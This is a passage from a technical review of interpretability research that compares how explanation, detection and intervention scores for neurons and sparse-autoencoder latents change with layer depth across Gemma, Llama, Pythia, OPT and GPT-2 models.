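The gap was wider in Llama 3.1 8B, where neurons scored 0.53 and 0.55, barely above chance, and residual-stream latents scored 0.83 and 0.81. Yet Choi and colleagues, who kept the best of 25 explanations and used a fine-tuned simulator, got high simulation scores for many neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Because results differ this much between methods, it is hard to compare a trend for neurons from one study with a trend for latents from another.

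### Layers 9, 20 and 31

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) scored far more latents in the same model, but at only three depths. They compared three types of SAE, each with about 131,000 latents. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output at layers 9, 20 and 31, with five or six levels of sparsity for each combination. They then scored 1,000 latents from each of the 154 resulting dictionaries, or about 51,000 per layer. Gemini Flash wrote the explanations and simulated the activations.

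Layer 20 had the lowest simulation scores of the three layers, and attention output had the lowest of the three sites. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say this is consistent with their other findings, which mostly concern how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations and how often latents fire. That suggests the layer 20 dictionaries may simply be worse. In one SAE type, about 40% of latents at layer 20 were dead.

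The scoring was also unusually lenient. Gemini Flash simulated activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, although it could not see the true values. An explanation that fits only those passages would still score well. All the passages activated the latent, so the test did not penalise explanations that also fit text where the latent is inactive.

Five human raters judged another 405 latents, 135 from each layer, and found the three types of SAE similarly interpretable. The published ratings are grouped by type of SAE, not by layer.

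One of the three types, JumpReLU, sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 such SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Paulo and colleagues surveyed dictionaries from this suite. Raw activations can differ in size by orders of magnitude between layers, so Lieberum and colleagues rescaled them before training, which let them use the same learning rate for every layer. Rescaling removes one reason for the dictionaries to differ in quality, but they still differ in sparsity. *Gemma Scope* repeats the simulation scores from *Jumping Ahead* with the three layers pooled.

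### A peak in the middle of Gemma 2 2B

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) tested dictionaries from the same suite for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. It compared residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 latents each at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Those at layers 10 and 15 scored highest.

Their benchmark uses 5,000 pairs of short stories written by GPT-4.1 and involves no explanations. The two stories in each pair give opposite pictures of one subject. For example, one story describes a computer that solves every problem instantly, and the other describes an inert device that cannot add two numbers. The researchers averaged each latent's activation over each story and recorded the largest difference between the two stories for any latent. They added a similar measure of how far the latents' activity on the pair departed from their average over all pairs, then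 subtracted a penalty for dictionaries with more active latents.

Each part of the score depends on the single most responsive latent. A dictionary could score well with a few latents that separate the stories cleanly, even if it had thousands that nobody could explain. Because the stories differ in meaning, the test probably also favours layers that represent meaning, even if latents elsewhere are just as easy to describe.

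The benchmark's rankings agree fairly well with explanation scores from SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs (rank correlation 0.71). But the SAEs that Gulko and colleagues describe using for this check differed in type and width and all came from layer 12, so the agreement does not show that the benchmark ranks layers correctly.

### Four depths in eight models

SAEBench's interpretability score is close to a detection score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines it as the share of correct predictions when a language model writes a description of a latent and then predicts which of a set of new passages activate that latent.

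Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, applied this method to eight models at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth. The models were GPT-2 Small, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote and tested the explanations.

In the study, putting adjectives before a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun. The latents active on "yellow shovel", for example, are not simply those for "shovel" plus some more for "yellow". With one adjective, the share switched off rose with depth and levelled off at around half in deeper layers.

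Bolik and colleagues scored up to 100 latents per layer from each of three groups: latents that the adjective switched off, latents that stayed active, and a random sample of the dictionary as a control. Only the control group represents the whole dictionary, so it is the relevant one for depth, and they report no depth trend in its scores. Differences between the groups were small, with the switched-off latents tending to score slightly lower.

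This result is consistent with scores that stay flat across layers, but it is a weak test because the samples were small and the study was not designed to compare layers. The study also discarded latents that had no activations left after the strongest examples were set aside, so very rare latents are missing here too.

### How dictionaries differ between layers

Reconstruction quality can vary widely between layers even when researchers train every dictionary the same way. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of several models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the SAEs accounted for 93% of the variance in the activations at layer 0, 58% at layer 6 and 71% at layer 14. In Pythia-160M, the figure fell from 99% at layer 0 to 76% at layer 4, then rose to 87% at layer 10.

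The first layer has the best dictionaries by this measure but some of the worst when measured by absorption. Absorption happens when a specific latent replaces a general one in some cases where both should activate. For example, a latent for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate latent covers that word. An explanation of the general latent would then predict activations that never occur.

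Absorption scores (lower is better) fell from 95.5 at layer 0 of Pythia-160M to 8.2 at layer 6. In Llama they were 80.7 at layer 0 and 0.1 at layer 14, but layer 6 was as bad as layer 0. The researchers warn that these results are noisy. They also come from MLP outputs, so they cannot show that absorption caused the low early scores in Gemma's residual stream.

The same study compared SAEs with transcoders, which also use a small number of active latents but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Transcoder latents were easier to explain. In Pythia-160M, with 32 active latents, the average detection score was 79% for transcoders and 70% for SAEs, and the simulation score was 0.46 for transcoders and 0.28 for SAEs. The study reports only one average of each score per model and dictionary type, so these numbers do not show how scores vary with depth. Transcoders would still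 suit a survey by layer, because they describe what a single block computes.

Some of the material for better surveys already exists. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The suite covers the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, and includes transcoders, according to a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Scoring its MLP latents with Choi and colleagues' simulator would put them on the same scale as neurons from nearly the same model.

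*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen models, but only for the residual stream. Each set of dictionaries has the same number of active latents at all layers, either 50 or 100, so a survey that used them would avoid the jumps in sparsity between Gemma's layers. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* adds SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, including SAEs for their attention and MLP outputs.

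### Comparing the surveys

| Survey | Model | Dictionary | Layers | Score | Latents per layer | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Residual stream, 1,024 latents | All | Simulation | 150 | Lead over other directions shrinks |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | Residual stream, 131,072 latents | Early to late | Detection and fuzzing | About 300 | Lowest in the earliest layers, then flat |
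| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, 42 layers | Three sites, about 131,000 latents | 9, 20, 31 | Simulation, on the explainer's passages | About 51,000 | Lowest at layer 20 |
| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, 26 layers | Residual stream, about 16,000 latents | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | Contrast between stories | Whole dictionary | Highest at layers 10 and 15 |
| Bolik and colleagues | Eight models, up to 27B parameters | Mainly residual stream, several types | About 25%, 50%, 65%, 85% of depth | SAEBench accuracy | Up to 100 | None reported |

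The ranking of layers within a row is more informative than the size of scores in different rows, partly because wider dictionaries score higher. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues got a median detection score of 0.70 with about 16,000 latents per layer and 0.74 with 131,072. The scorer also matters, particularly for simulation. On the same explanations, the median simulation score was 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer and 0.29 with Llama 3.1 70B, while the median fuzzing scores were identical.

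Even how layers rank may depend on the type of score. Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 explanations, from four layers of Gemma 2 9B. Simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores but only 0.44 with detection scores. One latent in layer 8, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise the addresses but not predict which parts of them would activate the latent. If latents like this are more common at some depths, simulation scores will dip there but fuzzing scores will not.

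This could explain why the two surveys of Gemma 2 9B differ, as could the mix of SAE types and sparsity levels. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found the lowest scores at layer 20, although all three layers they tested lie in the flat part of Paulo and colleagues' curve. Their result conflicts more sharply with that of Gulko and colleagues, since layer 20 is about halfway through the 9B model and Gulko and colleagues' scores peak around the middle of the 2B model. But the Gulko benchmark measures something so different that both results could be right.

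The evidence for low scores in the earliest layers comes mainly from one survey. Rajamanoharan and colleagues started at layer 9 and Bolik and colleagues about a quarter of the way through each model, so both would have missed a dip confined to the first few layers. Cunningham and colleagues could have missed it too, because one layer of Pythia-70M is a sixth of the model, equivalent to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B. Gulko and colleagues tested layer 0 and found that it scored below the middle layers. Their test uses no explanations, and its result is weak support for the dip.

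## What activates units at different depths

The low scores in Gemma's first layers are surprising if each early unit tracks a single token. Several groups have classified units by what activates them, without using explanation scores. On average, deeper units respond to more context and more abstract patterns, at least up to the middle of the network. But there are many exceptions, including some simple late units, some first-layer neurons that respond to the topic of the surrounding text, and many early neurons that have a long list of unrelated triggers.

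### Sorting patterns by hand

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They labelled a pattern shallow if it was something like a repeated phrase, and semantic if it was a shared topic.

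Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common from layer 10 on. One neuron in layer 1 fired on text ending in "substitutes". A neuron in layer 6 fired on "base" or "bases" in military contexts, a pattern the students counted as both shallow and semantic. A neuron in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows, though the passages had no particular wording in common.

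Ten neurons are a small sample of the 4,096 in each layer, and only one student judged each neuron. Geva and colleagues therefore ran a larger test that required no judgement about meaning. For 100 neurons per layer, they removed one token from the text that activated each neuron most and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed the activation less in the upper layers, which is consistent with those neurons depending less on the current word.

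The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. A one-sentence explanation would miss part of what activates a typical neuron, even among its strongest activations.

Two years later, Elhage and colleagues found a similar pattern in their softmax linear unit models and described the early and late layers in more detail. One early neuron fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending", which the model receives as "Trend" and "ing". Separate early neurons respond to the character "<" in Python code, chat logs and web markup. Elhage and colleagues called this de-tokenization, because the neurons turn arbitrary pieces of text into meaningful units. Late neurons, such as the one that helps spell "stragglers", turn meaningful units back into pieces of text.

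These early neurons track tokens only loosely. The "ing" neuron's activation depends on the previous token, and the "<" neurons' activations depend on the kind of text. The researchers had made almost no progress on early neurons in ordinary models, despite considerable effort, before they changed the activation function.

Both studies relied on the text that activates a neuron most, an approach that Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about.

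### Detectors for single tokens

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) uses all of a neuron's activations, in Meta's OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT neurons use ReLU, so each is either at zero or active, and the paper simply records which tokens activate it.

To count as a token detector, a neuron had to pass three tests:

1. Five or fewer tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
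2. It fires at least 95% of the time that one of these tokens appears. Tokens that fail this test are dropped.
3. The remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

Neurons that pass all the tests depend little on context. The largest model had 5,351 of these token detectors, including one in layer 5 that detects "weather" in its various spellings and one in layer 10 that detects "he", "him" and "himself". Voita and colleagues looked at the first half of the model, which has about 1.2 million neurons, so roughly one in 220 is a token detector. A substantial share of early neurons in the largest models passed the first test, but many of those presumably also need the right context.

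Many early neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of varied text, including more than 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A survey of interpretability scores would exclude them, as it would dead latents, so the average for an early layer could describe less than a third of its neurons.

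More than 80% of the token detectors also wrote to the residual stream in a direction that suppresses the token they detected. The model therefore removes some information about the current token before it reaches later layers.

A third group of neurons responds to position. In the smallest model, ten neurons in the second layer each fire over certain ranges of positions, regardless of the text, and together they cover the whole 2,048-token input.

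Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found token and position neurons at similar depths in a different family of models. They compared five copies of the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, trained from different random starting points, and looked for neurons that activated on the same text in every copy. They then ran several hundred automated tests on these neurons, each measuring how much of a neuron's variation could be explained by a simple label, such as whether the token contains a digit.

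Neurons that responded to single tokens were mostly in the first two layers, and position neurons were in layers 0 to 2. Neurons that responded to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. Grammatical neurons, such as those for plurals or negation, were not concentrated at any depth. Neurons that promoted a coherent set of next tokens became increasingly common after the network's midpoint.

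This is good evidence that the order is not specific to one training run. But in the copy examined most closely, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, most of them with clear interpretations, met the threshold for consistency, so the other 99% could be arranged differently.

### Early neurons with many triggers

Early layers have to handle phrases as well as single tokens. "Social security" means something that neither word means alone, and a language has a huge number of such phrases. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for neurons that detect them in seven Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a feature was present in the text from the activations of one or a few neurons.

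For each of 21 compound words, researchers looked for neurons that fired on the whole phrase but not on either word in other combinations. They found many that seemed almost perfect, but on a much wider range of text, each of these neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

The model can still identify the phrase "social security" by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer all fire on it, but their other triggers differ, so their summed activation is higher for "social security" than for nearly everything else. This works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two phrases that share a neuron never activate it at the same token.

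Voita and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that early layers have few patterns to represent relative to their number of neurons, so the model can dedicate neurons to some of them. The two accounts are compatible if they describe different patterns, such as tokens and phrases. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but far more phrases are possible. Model size may also matter, since the largest OPT model has more than twice as many neurons per layer as the largest Pythia model, and Voita and colleagues found more dedicated neurons in larger models. If that trend continues, early neurons could be easier to explain in large models than in small ones.

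Cammarata disputes the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. He attributes most of the classic examples to a more orderly process he calls recursive generalization. His best-known case is a neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A short explanation of one of Pythia's early neurons would still have to leave out most of its triggers, whatever the reason it has so many.

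### Context neurons in the middle and at the start

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* also found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that each seem to represent one abstract property of a text. A neuron in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B fires on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Others respond to French text or to patents.

The researchers tested these neurons by setting their activations to zero. In the smallest model, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, zeroing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The researchers could not rule out that these neurons also respond to something very rare.

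*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found that even in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, hundreds of the 3,072 neurons respond to high-level properties of the surrounding text. Attention runs before the MLP block in GPT-2, and some first-layer attention heads weight the surrounding tokens in a stable way. Their combined output is roughly a linear summary of the nearby text, from which a neuron can detect the general subject without further layers.

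Whether first-layer neurons can respond to earlier tokens depends on the architecture. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP block run in parallel, so first-layer neurons receive only the current token. The claim that early units track tokens is therefore true of Pythia's first layer by design, but it is false for hundreds of first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small.

### Semantic regexes

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed classification of dictionary latents. It replaces free-form English explanations with a small formal language, loosely modelled on the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. The language's main components range from exact strings to broad categories.

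| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Anything in a category of meaning | "red" or "blue", for the category of colours |
| Context | Another component, but only in a certain kind of text | A colour in political text, which includes "Green Party" but not "green apple" |

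A description can put components in sequence, offer alternatives or mark a part as optional. For example, the description "a colour, then 'and' or 'or', then another colour" would match both "black and white" and "green or yellow".

Boggust and colleagues described 1,000 latents from each layer of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and Gemma 2 2B (26 layers). For Gemma, they used two dictionaries, with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents per layer. They used GPT-4o-mini to generate a description of each latent in the new language from the ten examples that activated it most strongly.

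The average number of components per description rose with depth in both models. Descriptions with one component became less common, and sequences and lists of alternatives more common. The components also became more abstract, with fewer lexemes and more fields. Boggust and colleagues concluded that latents become more complex deeper in the model.

However, the measurement depends on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the descriptions whose length and abstraction the researchers measured. If it doesn't identify what a set of examples has in common, it may list them one by one or give a broad category, and either would make the latent look more complex than it is. The description of one latent with no clear pattern lists "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and an arrow, among other things. If such latents become more common with depth, the average description would get longer even if the clear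 latents stayed equally simple.

GPT-4o-mini also produced identical descriptions only about a third of the time when it saw different samples of text for the same latent. Random variation should average out over 1,000 latents, but a tendency to write longer descriptions for late layers would not.

Two results make a large error of this kind less likely. The formal descriptions did about as well as ordinary English explanations on standard tests, although GPT-4o-mini judged those tests too. In a separate study, 24 AI experts used each description to write phrases that should or should not activate a latent, and they did as well or better with the formal descriptions on nine of 12 latents. But Boggust and colleagues had chosen latents with accurate descriptions, so this study provides little evidence about the muddled ones.

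### How much text a latent reads

A measure called feature nonlocality avoids the problem by using no language model as a judge. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, define it from how strongly each preceding token affects a latent. If z is the latent's activation and x(t) is the embedding of the token at position t, the influence of that token is

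J(t) = ‖∂z/∂x(t)‖²

This is large if a small change to the token's embedding would change the activation a lot. Dividing each J(t) by the total gives shares p(t) that add up to 1, and the nonlocality is their entropy in bits:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A latent that depends on a single token has a nonlocality of 0 bits. Nonlocality is 3 bits if eight tokens matter equally, and 7 bits if all 128 tokens in Lin and colleagues' usual window do. They average nonlocality over the places where the latent fires most strongly.

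In Gemma 2 2B, average nonlocality rose over the first half of the network and levelled off around layers 13 to 16. The pattern was the same in other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and for encyclopedia articles, maths problems and code. This supports the first half of the trend in semantic regexes. If descriptions keep getting longer after the midpoint, it is probably not because latents depend on more context.

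Depending on more context is also slightly different from being more abstract. Lin and colleagues tested the connection by inserting the tokens most associated with a latent into unrelated text. They classed the latent as token-driven if those tokens alone activated it. In a version of Llama 8B trained for reasoning, a randomly chosen context-dependent latent had a higher nonlocality than a randomly chosen token-driven one 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer.

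But the average rose slightly with depth even within each class, from 4.03 bits at layer 10 to 4.19 at layer 12 for token-driven latents and from 4.57 to 4.71 for context-dependent ones. The nonlocality of the whole residual stream follows a similar curve to that of the latents, so some of the trend may reflect attention mixing context into the entire stream, including the parts that simple latents read.

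Latents in the same layer also differ widely in nonlocality. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a latent that responds to the name "Robert" depends almost entirely on a single token, while one that responds to expressions of uncertainty has a nonlocality of 5 bits.

A more extreme case comes from layer 17 of the Llama model, just past the middle. Lin and colleagues examined 25 latents that another group's method selects to defend against jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safeguards. Of these, 21 fired almost exclusively on the first token of the input, rather than on signs of harmful intent, and had a nonlocality of zero. Those 21 also accounted for most of the improvement in the defence.

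*ScopeSAE* (2026) found further signs of simple latents at all depths, using a method that selects a layer separately for each token. For latents in a category that combined token-level patterns, syntax and noise, 40.1% of the selections were from deep layers and 25.5% from shallow ones. Latents for families of related words mostly drew on shallow layers, but 34.8% of their selections were from deep ones. Because the residual stream carries token information forward, the selection of a deep layer does not show that the model computed the pattern there.

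### Complexity and explainability

The complexity of the pattern that activates a unit only partly determines its explanation score. The score also depends on whether the explainer notices the pattern, whether a sentence can state it, and whether the scorer can apply that sentence to new text.

Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M shows how a token-level unit can score badly. It fires on "factors" after "prime", on the start of "Covenant" after "International", and on many other short phrases. Each trigger is simple, but there are too many to list in a sentence. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* reports that 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations over 10 billion tokens were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explainer given only those examples would probably describe the neuron as a detector for these words.

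Suppose this explanation matched 5 of 100 activating passages drawn from the neuron's full range, and the scorer correctly rejected all 100 non-activating passages. Detection accuracy would be 105/200, or about 0.53, barely better than chance. If the activating passages came only from the strongest activations and 80 of the 100 matched, the same explanation would score 0.90.

Position neurons are even simpler, since a range of positions fully describes the clearest of them. But an explainer given short excerpts can't determine where in the input they came from, so it would find either no pattern in the words or a coincidental one.

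An explainer can also make the description of a simple pattern misleading by adding detail. In Boggust and colleagues' study with AI experts, one latent fired on "expected to", and its English explanation added that the phrase expresses anticipation or prediction. One participant therefore thought that a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means would not activate the latent, but it activated strongly.

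The French neuron is the opposite case. Recognising French takes knowledge of a whole language, but the two-word explanation "French text" is good, and any capable scorer can apply it. The explanation is imperfect because the neuron also fires on French names in text in other languages. Similarly, Paulo and colleagues' layer 20 latent for online accounts and transactions had a better fuzzing score than either of their layer 0 latents for nouns.

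Short descriptions of abstract units can fail too. GPT-4o-mini described one latent as the category "musician". The latent fires on the names of famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift, so the description wrongly implies that it would fire on "guitarist".

Complexity has several aspects, and different measures can rank the same units differently. Neuron 111 would need a very long semantic regex but probably has low nonlocality, since each of its triggers is a few tokens long. The French neuron would need a very short regex, though its activation may depend on many tokens. Both would have high token entropy because they fire on many different tokens.

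This makes the results for Gemma less contradictory than they look. Early-layer latents had the simplest descriptions in the 2B model but the lowest explanation scores in the 9B model. If scores depended mainly on complexity, the early layers should have scored best. Early latents may have scored low because they had many unrelated triggers, but then their regexes should have been long, and they were short on average. GPT-4o-mini may have missed the extra triggers because it saw only the ten strongest examples. Boggust and colleagues scored descriptions of 100 latents in every layer but compared the scores by model and method. Breaking those scores down by layer and description length would show whether simpler latents get better explanations.

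## Late layers: describing units by their effect on the output

Early units can score badly because one sentence cannot list all their triggers. A late unit may score badly even though it is easy to understand, because its effect on the output is simple but its activation-based explanation has to describe a complicated trigger.

### A latent for reputation

Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. When they increased the latent's activation, the model produced words associated with reputation. They found no simple description of the text that activates it, and its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6, compared with a median of 0.74 for the latents they used to test their methods.

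The latent fires where the next word is likely to concern reputation. To apply this rule, a scorer has to predict the next word, which means approximating what Gemma has computed by layer 32. Two invented examples, "The scandal badly damaged the company's" and "After thirty years in the trade, she was widely", could both activate such a latent, though they share no topic or wording. An explainer that looks for shared features in the text will find little, while the words the latent promotes form a short, coherent list.

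The reputation latent is output-focused, meaning its effect on the next token is simpler to state than the inputs that activate it. Paulo and colleagues expect such units to become harder to explain from their inputs as models improve, because their activation can depend on a difficult computation while their effect stays simple. An explainer could still write "places where a word about reputation is likely to come next", and a strong enough scorer could use that explanation. The low score therefore partly reflects how capable the explainer and scorer are.

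### Three ways to measure an effect

The cheapest method is vocabulary projection, which needs no text at all. Researchers take the vector v that a unit adds to the residual stream and treat it as if it were the model's final state:

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result, w, has one number for every token in the vocabulary. The unit promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and suppresses those with the lowest. A language model can then use these two groups of tokens to write an output-based description.

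Vocabulary projection ignores all computation between the unit and the output. This matters little in the last layer or two, but at layer 5 of a 42-layer model, the projection omits any effect the unit's vector has on the 36 later layers.

Token change measures a unit's effect on the output, including its effect through the later layers. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, ran a model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each and recorded its logits, the numbers it assigns to every possible next token. They then fixed one unit's activation at a high value, ran the prompts again and averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions. GPT-4o mini wrote a description from the 20 tokens whose logits changed most in each direction. However, a random prompt may be nothing like the text in which the unit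 normally fires.

Both methods produce descriptions, which still need a score. Paulo and colleagues' intervention score tests a description on text that the model writes while they amplify the latent:

1. They sample 40 prompts that activate the latent at different strengths and cut each one off at the first token where it fires.
2. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, sees ten of the prompts, along with the next tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers amplified the latent. It writes a short phrase, such as "numbers".
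3. The model under study continues each of the other 30 prompts twice, once normally and once with the latent amplified, for up to eight tokens.
4. The scorer reads each continuation and estimates how probable the phrase is as a description of what the text contains in unusual amounts.

The score is the average of

log p(phrase | amplified text) − log p(phrase | normal text)

If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the amplified text and 0.001 after the normal text, the difference in log probability is log 20, or about 3.0. A description that fits both texts equally well scores 0.

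Amplifying any latent strongly enough can make it look interpretable, because the model will repeat the same word whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at a fixed strength, measured by KL divergence, which is how far the amplified model's next-token probabilities depart from its normal ones. They adjust how much they amplify each latent until the divergence is within about 10% of a target.

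At layer 32, latents with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, as one would expect if some latents score badly because they are output-focused. But the correlation was weak, and it comes from one layer. There was little correlation in early layers because almost all the intervention scores were low. There was also little correlation in layer 41, the last layer, even though output-focused latents should be common there, and Paulo and colleagues had no clear explanation.

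Average intervention scores rose with depth, probably because later latents are closer to the output. But being close to the output is not enough to produce an interpretable effect, since amplifying random directions produced none, even in late layers.

### Explanations that miss the effect

An explanation can have a high simulation score and still fail to capture what a unit does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* reports two tests of GPT-4's explanations for GPT-2 XL. In the first, the researchers sampled 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each explanation, and the neurons fired on 64% of them. One neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Only half of the strings that activated the neurons fitted the explanations.

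The second test measured whether neurons carry a concept through to the output. Suppose the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but some neurons are set to the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001. The researchers ran this kind of test for numbers, verbs, locations and expressions of time, each time comparing the neurons whose explanations best matched the concept with randomly chosen neurons.

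The two groups had about the same effect, except on numbers, where the explanations did somewhat better than chance. Neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the concept had a much larger effect. So there were neurons that carried the concepts, but the explanations mostly failed to identify them.

The effects also varied with depth. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect. In the middle and later layers, replacing activations had an effect only when done across several consecutive layers. A late neuron with a correct explanation may therefore show no effect on its own because many neurons carry the concept together.

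Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well both kinds of description captured what activates a unit and how the unit affects the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used a description to write five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average peak activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the unit while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random units. GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so a random guess would be right a third of the time.

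They sampled 40 latents per layer from each of several dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 Small, and 80 neurons per layer from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows some of the pass rates, averaged over all layers.

| Source of the description | Output test, Gemma residual-stream latents | Input test, Llama neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 49.2% | 85.6% |
| Activating passages, best of many (Choi and colleagues) | Not tested | 89.8% |
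| Vocabulary projection | 56.5% | 71.2% |
| Token change | 54.9% | 74.0% |

Input-based descriptions did better on the input test, and output-based descriptions did better on the output test. The two columns are not comparable, and the input test is easier for neurons than for latents. A neuron activates at least slightly on almost any text, so a useless description should pass about half the time. A latent is usually at zero, and a description fails if the latent stays at zero on all ten sentences.

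Combining the sources improved results on both the input and output tests. Descriptions of Gemma's residual-stream latents passed the input test about 57% of the time when they were based on activating passages alone, and 67% when the projected tokens were added. Knowing what a latent promotes therefore seems to help predict when it fires, as one would expect for latents like the one for reputation. Some of the gain may come from length, because a longer description gives Gemini more chances to include an activating token.

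Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from vocabulary projection did worst on the output test in early layers and gradually improved with depth. The best descriptions of units in MLP blocks passed the test only 45–50% of the time, compared with about 66% for residual-stream latents. A single MLP block changes the residual stream only a little, which may make its units harder to steer.

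The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 Gemma latents, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases the two were similar. In 23% the output-based description named a broader concept, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made more sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. In one example of how the two can combine, a unit fires on text about competition in business and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so either description alone would be misleading.

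Output-based descriptions can also help with units that surveys leave out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such descriptions to write prompts for Gemma latents that had seemed dead. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP blocks. A prompt with a single ordinary token was enough for most of the activated latents.

### Where output-focused units are

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how latents' roles change with depth. They sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and used vocabulary projection to list each latent's top 20 tokens. Their input score is the share of a latent's most activating tokens that appear on its list.

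Their output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the listed tokens more likely. They amplify it on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens and probability p, they compute

(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity for the model without amplification. A score close to 1 means that the model has become almost certain to produce a listed token.

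In the first half of both models, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in between scored low on both. One layer 8 latent fires on "primary" and has it on its list, so its input score was high (0.82), but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers amplified the latent strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent with "hair" on its list had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

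An input score of 0 means that a latent fires on different tokens from those it promotes, not that its activations are hard to explain. A latent that fired on "curly" and promoted "hair" would score 0, although both its input and its output are easy to describe. Likewise, low scores on both measures in the middle layers could come from latents that are easy to describe.

The high input scores in early layers may partly arise because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. An early latent that detects "primary" can therefore point in a direction that the projection also maps to "primary", even if the latent doesn't help predict that word. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, so the overlap might be smaller there.

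Latents at the same depth also vary. When Arad and colleagues amplified latents from late layers, the generated texts contained an average of about 0.8 listed tokens per text. The average was between 1.1 and 1.4 for the late-layer latents with the highest output scores.

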